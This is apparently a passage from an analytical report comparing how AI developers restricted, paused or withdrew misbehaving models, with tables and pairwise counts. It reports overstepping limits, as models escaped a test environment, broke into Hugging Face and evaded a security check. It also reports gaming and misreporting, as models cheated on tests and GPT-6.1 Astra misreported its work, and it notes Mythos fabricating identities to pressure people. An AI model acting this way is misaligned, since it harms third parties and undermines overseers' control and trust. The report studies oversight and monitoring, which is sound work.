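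Government pressure can override such promises. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both on 12 June to comply with US export controls. It restored them on 1 July, according to a notice written for Claude and quoted by Willison (2026). The suspension shows that a company can take its newest models offline at short notice, though it doesn't count as a developer's response to misbehaviour.

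### Versions, features and products

The four systems differ more in what their developers removed than in whether the product stayed available. The table omits GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 and its retirement in 2026 because OpenAI presented neither as a response to misbehaviour.

| Case | Harm | Most severe response | What the developer cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Mostly potential | Rollback (5) | The newest version |
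| ChatGPT lawsuits (2025–26) | Deaths, alleged | Patch (3), or feature cut off (4) if limits for minors count | Some content for minors |
| Grok's posts (2025) | Offence | Feature cut off (4) | Text replies on X, briefly |
| Grok's images (2026) | Privacy loss, with psychological injury possible | Feature cut off (4) | Sexualised editing of real people's photographs on X |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Not graded | No withdrawal | No announced cut to the model |

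In these cases, developers didn't respond more severely to greater harm. OpenAI responded most severely to flattery and more mildly to alleged deaths. This pattern makes more sense if companies choose the easiest effective repair than if they are punishing the model. OpenAI could trace the flattery to a single update and undo it, but it had no earlier version of ChatGPT that it knew to be safe for people in crisis.

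Developers responded more severely to misbehavior in parts of their flagship models than commercial value alone would predict. OpenAI rolled back an update after four days, and xAI eventually disabled a feature for all users, including paying customers. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved before release. None of these decisions required a company to stop selling its main product.

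A better test of whether a company would give up its flagship model would be a fault that affects every version and can't be fixed by removing a feature. The closest case is the weakness of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations, where OpenAI chose to keep allowing long conversations and improve the safeguards.

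## Company disclosures about unreleased and internal models

During 2026 OpenAI paused, delayed or cancelled several unreleased models. These decisions are a stronger test of whether commercial value protects misbehaving AI systems than a company's treatment of most products on sale. A developer's next flagship may be worth more to it than the current one, because future revenue depends on keeping up with rivals, and each week of delay gives those rivals time to release something better. The developer is also often the first to notice the misbehaviour, so it could say nothing and carry on. If commercial value does protect AI systems, developers should be especially lenient with unreleased models.

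Delaying a model's release has a different cost from withdrawing a model, because the company can keep selling its existing model and loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in. Some internal models would never have earned revenue directly, because they are research prototypes or staff tools whose value lies in the research they speed up. Taking such a model away from staff still counts as a withdrawal, because they are its users, even though customers notice nothing.

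### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was giving staff limited access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model got around the limits of its test environment to publish a result that its instructions allowed it to share only inside the company. In another task it deliberately evaded a security check. Earlier models had usually given up when they met such obstacles.

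OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can stop them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the missed failures to be minor. It then restored limited access.

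OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted. It published this account on 20 July, about two months after it announced the mathematical result, and staff had been using the model again for several weeks by the time the account came out. If the pause began after the announcement, it lasted less than about six weeks.

This was a temporary withdrawal, the second most severe step on the scale. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon called the model "a well loved system" and said that taking it down had slowed the company's own research. The harm was slight. Some participants in a public programming contest copied a technique the model had published, and OpenAI quickly closed the submission. Nobody outside the company seems to have known about the pause at the time, so public attention can't easily explain it. OpenAI appears to have acted because of what the model might do next.

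Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account. But he objected that the company then resumed using a severely misaligned model, with better monitoring. He compared the model to a person who keeps trying to get around a security system and would be locked out for good. He thought the right response might even be to abandon the training run and start again, though he accepted that this was currently an unreasonably high bar.

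OpenAI could reply that it changed the model as well as the monitoring, since it reported that the extra training kept the model aligned for longer. The replay test doesn't settle the disagreement, because OpenAI reported how many bad actions the safeguards caught, not how many the model attempted. If Mowshowitz is right, the withdrawal was severe while it lasted but ended before OpenAI fixed the underlying fault.

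### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on the same day that its investigators linked other OpenAI models to a much more serious incident. Earlier in July, models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and communicated through unapproved channels. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere.

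OpenAI missed several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw models communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the models' activity caused an outage in an internal software service, and OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. The people who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. Jayachandran similarly attributed slow car recalls to poor sharing of information about serious faults within a company.

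OpenAI also had monitoring software that could have flagged the behaviour but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

#### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI responded much more strongly after it discovered the break-in. It stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release.

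OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold lasted at most 40 days, counting from the security alert that started the investigation on 19 July. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Outside experts cited in Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought the computing power for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its November revenue of about $137 million a day, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than three hours. The research delays must have cost more, since the company also moved staff from other work to security and safety.

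Some of the cost is also permanent. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading released model at the time, use tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run these models. If the monitored work made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add about 2 per cent to the total. When the system raises its most serious type of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

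OpenAI reported that the incident had not affected the availability of its products, and Forlini reports that work on products for customers continued during the pause. OpenAI gave up research time and probably some future revenue, but it did not have to stop selling its products.

#### A prototype and a flagship in the same incident

OpenAI treated the models that took part in the break-in very differently. An internal prototype that the company had never intended to release carried out most of the attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it. The company kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a smaller part in the attack, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

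This comparison controls for more than the earlier product pairs, because both models misbehaved in the same test in the same month. OpenAI gave up the model that would never earn anything and kept the one customers were paying for, as the value explanation predicts.

But the prototype caused most of the damage, and safeguards that normally apply when customers use Sol were switched off for the test. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack other systems by more than a hundredfold. Keeping Sol on sale was therefore much less risky than running it in the test.

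Sol also had the prototype's underlying fault. OpenAI later built a test that resembled the conditions of the break-in, and Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials. OpenAI relied on safeguards to contain the fault in Sol, and it could probably have put the prototype back to work under similar ones, as it had done with the long-running model. Quarantining the prototype was less disruptive, because nobody outside the company depended on it.

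### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

This was mostly a response to Astra's capabilities rather than its behavior. OpenAI says the model took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Still, it is hard to separate the effect of Astra's capabilities from that of the break-in, which was only weeks earlier and led OpenAI to use some of the same measures. Forlini reports that the company described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it said the incident had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*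 reports that Sam Altman also said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

The delay followed a rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes what the company must do when a model reaches one. At the critical threshold, OpenAI had to slow development until adequate safeguards were in place. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra met that threshold but that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

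GPT-6 Astra went on limited release on 3 September, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That was 27 days after the announced slowdown. OpenAI had not set a launch date, so the release may have been delayed by more or less than 27 days. The company initially restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

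OpenAI had some evidence that the delay had been useful. In the test where Sol attacked surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, Astra never tried, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. But Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out that OpenAI's own safety documentation described Astra as much harder to monitor than earlier models and very aware of when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so Astra's perfect score is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests. OpenAI decided for itself when the delay could end, and it had a commercial interest in deciding that the safeguards were good enough.

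### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the company expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

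The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less likely to give up on a task, which was an improvement. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and making it persistent enough to be useful.

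Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, concluded that OpenAI had found a faulty product and, to its credit, hadn't shipped it. This reading makes the decision less surprising, because an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product to sell to businesses. OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel the release.

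The company also had good substitutes. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the cancellation. Customers kept those models, much as ChatGPT's users got their familiar version back after the rollback of GPT-4o.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, so it arrived at most two months after the planned release of GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 2 per cent, or about $2.7 million a day, 60 days without it would have cost about $164 million, a little more than one day's revenue. GPT-6 Astra was a larger advance. If it would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, a 27-day delay would have cost about $370 million, or less than three days' revenue. Both percentages are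 guesses, and the estimates leave out customers who might have moved to a rival permanently.

The cancellation may also have been less final than it sounded. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to keep using the underlying base model for research. If GPT-6.2 came from the same base, OpenAI in effect repaired GPT-6.1 and then sold it under a new number.

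The table sets out what OpenAI stopped in 2026 and what had happened to it by December.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted | Main cost | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to the long-running model | Undisclosed, perhaps under six weeks | Slower internal research | Limited access restored by early July |
| The prototype behind most of the break-in | No end date given | Loss of a research model | In quarantine as of August |
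| Research work that could run code or reach the internet | Varied by project | Engineering time and staff | Some work resumed by mid-August |
| Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks | Delayed research and releases | Resumed in August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | At most 40 days | Delay to future models | Restarted on 28 August |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | 27 days after the announced slowdown | Delayed sales | On sale since September |
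| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | Lost sales of an improved model | GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's main rivals had similar incidents in 2026, but no rival is known to have stopped as much work as OpenAI did. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. According to Axios, someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from an isolated environment. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities to pressure people who maintained a piece of software.

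On 14 August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It argued that the safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Four days later, OpenAI described its two-week pause in work. Anthropic did not pause work, but Axios reports that it limited some new models to selected partners at first and slowed some releases.

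The difference is hard to explain by the harm alone. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at the same level on its scale of loss-of-control risk. But one level can cover quite different events, and the break-in at Hugging Face was unusually extensive.

Ease of repair is a better explanation. Anthropic could correct a faulty internet setting without stopping its research, whereas OpenAI's models had found their own way out and had compromised the network they were trained on. But the faulty setting explains only how Anthropic's models reached outside systems, not why they attacked them. Anthropic concluded in September that its models' behaviour had been misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems they entered were real. The confidence it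 expressed in its safeguards in August therefore looks somewhat premature.

Meta also blamed a configuration error when it disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. It said an independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in September. It is unclear what either company then restricted, so their responses can't be placed on the severity scale. Meta's explanation may be correct, but blaming an outside tester also fits the strategy that Prahl and Goh identified.

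### Did written commitments make the response more severe?

OpenAI's use of its Preparedness Framework is the clearest example in these cases of a company restricting a valuable model because it had promised to. Without the framework, managers would have had to decide in August whether a possible danger justified delaying their next flagship model. By adopting the framework, OpenAI had largely made that decision before anyone knew which model it would affect or what the delay would cost. Committing in advance could weaken the effect of commercial value, because a company finds it easier to accept a hypothetical loss than an immediate one.

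Anthropic had pledged a similar pause but retreated from the pledge in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. It argued that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead, and it later warned investors that it would not slow down alone. OpenAI still had a rule requiring a slowdown and imposed one, whereas Anthropic did not slow down after dropping its rule.

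That is only one comparison, and the causation could run the other way, since a company willing to pause has less reason to abandon its promise. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Yet OpenAI paused some of its work within weeks of that finding.

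The framework also doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the break-in, more than two weeks before it decided that Astra might have reached the critical threshold. It had paused the long-running model even earlier. GPT-6.1 fell short on honesty and permission rather than on a cyber threshold, although OpenAI had announced six weeks earlier that it would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes one such requirement, an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

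A company can also rewrite its commitments when they become burdensome. In the announcement describing the pauses, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework now that its models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI said the revision would extend safeguards across training and deployment. A companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and names the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices. Regulators and courts can therefore compare what OpenAI does with what it has written, which gives it some reason not to weaken its commitments quietly.

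### How much restraint these cases show

OpenAI's decisions could mean that developers accept large costs when the danger is serious enough. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. It halted training on models it intended to sell while its closest competitor carried on. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave each an extra reason to look ahead of the other. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the industry.

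A more sceptical view is that OpenAI mostly paused things it could replace, while the public was watching, and resumed as soon as it reasonably could. Customers always had another model to use. The longest pause with a known end lasted about six weeks. The company released four new models between the break-in and December. Fortune (2026) reported in July that security researchers, executives and others across the industry were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned, and that US lawmakers were working on a bill for an AI "kill switch".

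Doing nothing would also have been risky for OpenAI. The models had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, so the company was a victim of the break-in as well as its source. Even without lawsuits or bad publicity, much of the harm from further misbehaviour would have fallen on OpenAI, since another break-in could have damaged its research or exposed its models. A company that cared only about its own interests would therefore have stopped to secure its network.

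The company also risked losing staff. Four people in senior safety, ethics or strategy roles had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort, but that more researchers would have left without a pause. A company that depends on a small number of specialists therefore has a commercial reason for restraint. Freedman also expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts last.

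OpenAI withdrew the long-running model from its staff before outsiders knew about the problem, and it seems to have decided against releasing GPT-6.1 before newspapers reported the decision, so publicity can't be the whole explanation. These are the best examples of restraint, and GPT-6.1 was probably worth a great deal. But the pause on the long-running model ended within weeks, and OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.1.

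The evidence therefore counts against a strong version of the value explanation, in which a company never sacrifices time or money on a valuable model unless forced to. It fits the cost model fairly well, because OpenAI gave up time, prototypes and individual versions, all of which cost far less than withdrawing a product that customers were using. Of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to testing whether OpenAI would withdraw such a product, and OpenAI chose safeguards instead.

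### What companies choose to disclose

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies themselves, and OpenAI controlled much of the timing of disclosure. It described the pause of its long-running model only after the model was back in use. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI disclosed its part in it. It did not reveal until late August that its staff had seen warning signs in May. It confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 on the day the Wall Street Journal reported it.

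Publicising a pause that ended well makes a developer look responsible, and news that a model is too powerful to release immediately can also work as advertising. A developer has much less reason to publicise an incident after which it changed nothing. If companies follow these incentives, the public record will overrepresent severe responses to internal misbehaviour. But companies can also have reasons to limit publicity. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI kept its write-up about the long-running model off its official social media account because it worried that people would dismiss the write-up as self-promotion.

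Outside assessments depend on the same disclosures. Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its developer, according to ZURB's summary of TechCrunch reporting. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, mostly because it had paused some work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan.

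These grades measure what companies have published, not how they would behave, so a company with a strict but secret plan would score badly. The grades also can't show that good plans lead to severe responses, because OpenAI's pause was itself one reason for its higher grade.

Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was surprised by how little the companies had said about handling a real escape. Legal caution about specific promises may be part of the reason. If a company publishes exactly when it will shut down a model, outsiders can check whether it did, and possibly sue if it didn't. With a vaguer plan, its managers can weigh the danger against the model's value when an escape happens.

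## All the cases in one table: harm, value, speed and press coverage

Someone who compares cases two or three at a time can pick those that support a favourite explanation. Counting across every possible pair prevents this, but it can't correct for how the cases became known.

The table below covers 21 responses. Harm runs from 0 to 3, where 0 means slight or only potential harm, 1 means offence, 2 means loss of money, data, privacy or reputation, and 3 means injury or death. An asterisk marks harm that is only alleged. Severity is the response's step on the seven-step scale.

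The value column gives absolute value first and then share of the firm. Absolute value is low if the system earned little or nothing, medium if it earned tens of millions of dollars a year, up to about $100 million, and high if it earned or was expected to earn billions. OpenAI's long-running model earned nothing but counts as medium because it sped up the company's research. Share of the firm is high if the developer's business depended on the system and low if it didn't.

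The two columns of days measure the time until the company first announced a change, so a promised fix counts but an apology doesn't. A question mark means the date or fact is unclear. The regulator column covers regulators, courts and prosecutors involved before the most severe step.

| Case | Harm | Value: absolute / share | Severity | Days from first incident | Days from major coverage | Regulator or court | Fallback | Reversed |
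|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 1 | Low / low | 7 | 1 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Bing Chat | 1 | High / low | 3 | 86 | 3 | No | No | Mostly |
| BlenderBot 3 | 1 | Low / low | 2 | No change | No change | No | ? | No change |
| Galactica | 1 | Low / low | 7 | 2–3 | ? | No | No | No |
| Meta's AI characters | 1 | High / low | 4 | ? | 15 | Yes | No | Planned |
| Gemini's images | 1 | High / low | 4 | 21 at most | ? | No | No | Yes |
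| Gemma | 2* | Low / low | 4 | ? | ? | No | ? | Yes, with a new version |
| Tessa | 0 | Low / low | 6 | 1 | ? | No | Yes | No |
| Kumma (FoloToy) | 0 | Low / high | 6 | Days | Days | No | ? | Yes |
| Replika | 1* | Medium / high | 4 | ? | ? | Yes | No | Partly |
| Character.AI | 3* | Medium / high | 4 | ? | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Replit | 2 | Medium / high | 3 | Days | Days | No | ? | No |
| Cruise | 3 | High / high | 6 | 24 | ? | Yes | No | Partly |
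| GPT-4o update | 0 | High / high | 5 | 3 | ? | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT lawsuits | 3* | High / high | 3 | 137 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Grok's posts | 1 | High / high | 4 | 1 at most | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's images | 2 | High / high | 4 | About 14 | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| OpenAI's long-running model | 0 | Medium / low | 6 | ? | Acted first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prototype in the Hugging Face break-in | 2 | Low / low | 6 | ? | 12 at most | No | ? | No |
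| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | High / high | 3 | ? | ? | No | ? | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 0 | High / high | 5 | ? | Acted first | No | Yes | No |

Some of these grades are debatable. Cruise gets a 6 for halting its driverless cars in 2023. The grade doesn't count General Motors' later decision to stop funding them, because that decision was mainly commercial. GPT-6.1 Astra gets a 5 because cancelling its release left customers with an earlier model, as a rollback does.

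The table omits OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, which ended one customer's access to a model but left it available to everyone else. It also omits the delay to GPT-6 Astra, because that was mostly a response to the model's capabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 is left out because its harm has no grade, and the test break-ins by Meta's and Google's models are left out because the companies' responses can't be graded.

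### When to start the clock

The day counts depend heavily on which incident is treated as the first, most clearly for Bing Chat. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a complaint a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The user said a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and then told her nobody would believe her if she reported it. Fortune couldn't confirm the replies were genuine, but Microsoft said Sydney was a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

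Microsoft limited Bing's conversations on 17 February 2023, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. This was 86 days after that complaint, but only ten days after the new Bing launched and three days after The Decoder (2023) reported the chatbot's strange replies. The same response can therefore look slow or fast depending on which date the count starts from.

Even the 86 days may exaggerate the delay. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that Microsoft had already spent months adjusting the models to fix aggressive replies, which outsiders could not see. The complaint also suggests that an earlier model had much the same fault, so going back to it would not have solved the problem.

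Meta's count of 15 days has a similar problem. It runs from 14 August 2025, when Reuters published *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), to 29 August, when Meta said it would temporarily limit teenagers' access to some AI characters (Reuters, 2025). But a letter to Meta from Senator Markey's office cites an earlier letter about the company's chatbots, dated 27 September 2023. Counting from then would give 702 days. The shorter count is fairer because a senator's warning isn't a documented incident, though Meta had longer to think about the risk than 15 days suggests.

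Some of the longer counts may be unfair to the company. The 137 days for ChatGPT run from Adam Raine's death to the day his parents sued, when OpenAI described the changes it planned. OpenAI may not have known about his death before the lawsuit.

A quick first step can also make a slow response look fast. Character.AI announced new safety measures when the first family sued over a death, so its delay after major coverage is recorded as zero, but it took another year to end open-ended chat for minors.

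Speed is a poor substitute for severity. Comparing the GPT-4o update with Cruise best separates speed from value, because both systems were worth a great deal to their developers. OpenAI made its first change within three days and then rolled the update back, and it lost very little by doing so. Cruise took 24 days to halt its driverless cars, but the halt stopped its whole business. Ranking the two responses by speed would make OpenAI's look stricter, even though Cruise's was more severe.

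Commercial value doesn't consistently predict how quickly developers respond in these cases. Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica within three days, but xAI acted on Grok's posts at least as quickly. Among the high-value systems with a known date for the first change, that change took from less than a day to 137 days.

How long a restriction lasts also matters. Microsoft quadrupled Bing's session limit within 36 days of imposing it, less than half the time between the first complaint and the limit. The 36 days are based on the date in Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), which is slightly earlier than Tech Newsday's.

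### Counting the pairs

Comparing Tay with Grok's images shows how the count works. Grok's images did more harm (2 against 1), and Grok was worth more to xAI than Tay was to Microsoft. But Microsoft withdrew Tay permanently (7), while xAI only cut off a feature (4). The milder response went to the case with more harm and more value, so this pair counts against the harm explanation and in favour of the value explanation.

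The 21 cases make 210 pairs. The harm count excludes pairs with equal harm, and the value count excludes pairs with equal value. The table lists pairs with equal severity as ties, and the percentages below leave them out. If harm or value made no difference, the case with more of it should get the more severe response in about half of the remaining pairs.

| Question | Yes | No | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
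| Did the more harmful case get the more severe response? | 41 | 92 | 26 |
| The same, without cases of alleged harm | 31 | 56 | 12 |
| Did the more valuable case get the milder response? | 83 | 31 | 24 |
| The same, with value as share of the firm | 58 | 31 | 21 |
| Absolute value, without cases of alleged harm | 57 | 18 | 9 |
| Share of the firm, without cases of alleged harm | 38 | 22 | 12 |

The more valuable case got the milder response in 83 of 114 pairs, or 73 per cent. When value is measured as a share of the firm, the figure falls to 65 per cent. Removing the four cases of alleged harm changes these figures only slightly, to 76 and 63 per cent.

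The more harmful case got the more severe response in only 31 per cent of pairs. Most of this result comes from the five cases with slight or only potential harm, whose developers all responded fairly severely. A near miss usually becomes public only if the company does something about it, so near misses that companies ignored are absent. The result therefore doesn't show that companies treat serious harm more leniently. Among the other 16 cases, the split was nearly even, with the more harmful case getting the more severe response in 27 pairs and the less harmful one in 32.

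The value explanation applies only to cases with equal harm, so the fairest test compares pairs of cases with the same harm grade. The more valuable case got the milder response in 23 of these pairs and the more severe response in seven, with seven ties. Five of the seven exceptions involve BlenderBot 3, which Meta left running although it earned nothing. Measuring value as a share of the firm gives 13 pairs that fit the explanation and four that contradict it.

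#### Where the effect of value comes from

Nearly all the support for the value explanation comes from comparisons involving systems that earned almost nothing. When one of these was paired with a medium- or high-value system, the more valuable system got the milder response in 68 pairs and the more severe response in 18. When medium-value systems were paired with high-value ones, the counts were 15 and 13. In these cases, developers seem to have responded more severely to systems that earned almost nothing, but no more mildly to systems worth billions than to those worth millions.

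The cost model would explain this, since withdrawing a system that earns nothing costs the developer little. But O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that few other products had come to depend on Tay or Galactica, so money may not be the reason.

#### How fragile the counts are

The table includes cases that were prominent and well documented, so the counts describe only these 21 responses, not AI incidents in general. A significance test would also be misleading, because each case appears in 20 pairs and one unusual case can shift many of them. Leaving out Tay, for example, reduces the number of pairs that favour the value explanation from 83 to 69 and removes none that contradict it.

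Six of the 21 responses are OpenAI's. Without them, the value count goes from 83–31 to 38–17, a similar proportion. If ChatGPT's restrictions for minors count as cutting off a feature rather than as a patch, the full count becomes 80–32.

Demos missing from the table are a bigger threat to this result. If four more companies had each left an offensive demo online and issued only a statement, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3, each demo would add 14 pairs against the value explanation, and the count would become 83 to 87. Four such demos could easily have escaped notice, because reporters are unlikely to cover a little-used chatbot that a little-known company leaves running.

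### Press attention as a cause

Direct testimony suggests that public criticism influenced at least one withdrawal. According to Gizmodo, Yann LeCun said Meta removed Galactica because the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". The team's notice didn't mention this. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reports that the notice thanked people for their feedback and said the demo was paused. Official announcements are therefore weak evidence of why a company acted.

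Timing is also weak evidence that press coverage led to a response. On 24 March 2016, Ingram wrote about Tay's racist posts, and Microsoft took the chatbot offline the same day. But Microsoft could read the posts itself, so they may have prompted both the coverage and the withdrawal.

#### What studies of other products found

Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, tried to determine whether news coverage causes recalls, using data on 22 carmakers in the United States between June 2009 and December 2020. For each month, they compared the number of news reports about the safety of a carmaker's vehicles with the number of vehicles it recalled voluntarily the next month. A recall counted as voluntary if the regulator hadn't opened an investigation first.

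Bad news might lead to recalls, but a serious defect could also cause both the bad news and the recall. To separate these explanations, the researchers used bad publicity about rival carmakers' social and environmental conduct, which tends to draw reporters to the whole industry but shouldn't directly affect whether a particular company recalls its cars.

Going from one news report a month to nine raised voluntary recalls by 75 per cent of their average. The effect was stronger when the coverage was more negative, and it appeared only for defects that could cause a crash, fire or death. News had no measurable effect on recalls that followed a regulator's investigation. These results support the attention explanation, but the lack of an effect for minor defects suggests that the influence of attention also depends on how serious the harm could be.

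This method is weaker if a carmaker and its rival buy the same faulty part, because news about the rival could reveal the defect in the carmaker's own cars. The rival's bad publicity would then be directly linked to the recall. The researchers got similar results with a method that doesn't rely on rivals' publicity, so this problem is less worrying.

Two of the researchers' other findings are relevant to AI. Social media posts by the public were associated with slightly fewer recalls once the researchers accounted for news coverage, so complaints there may not put the same pressure on a company as newspaper coverage does. Articles that focused on a recall's effect on profit and sales were also associated with fewer recalls, though the evidence was weak. The researchers suggest that such articles remind managers what a recall costs.

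Software may be a closer comparison to AI than cars are, because a vendor can repair a program without collecting it from customers. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how quickly software companies fixed security flaws. At any given moment, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws, whereas carmakers took longer to respond to severe defects.

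The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted the researchers' data and questioned the popular belief that disclosure speeds up repairs. The plot doesn't adjust for differences between flaws, so it doesn't refute the statistical result, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The study also measured only the speed of patches, so it doesn't show that publicity makes companies withdraw products.

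A company's response can also change its coverage, which is another reason to count only the articles published before the company acts. In *Managing the Message*, Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues (2012) examined ten years of recalls by American toy companies and treated the companies' actions as ways of managing their media coverage. They also found that coverage of a company became less positive when other toymakers recalled products.

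#### Coverage and value

Valuable products tend to attract more coverage. Astvansh and colleagues found that carmakers with higher prices got more safety news, even after they accounted for deaths and complaints. Price isn't the same as revenue, but a similar bias in AI coverage would be unsurprising, since readers are more interested in ChatGPT than in a chatbot they have never heard of.

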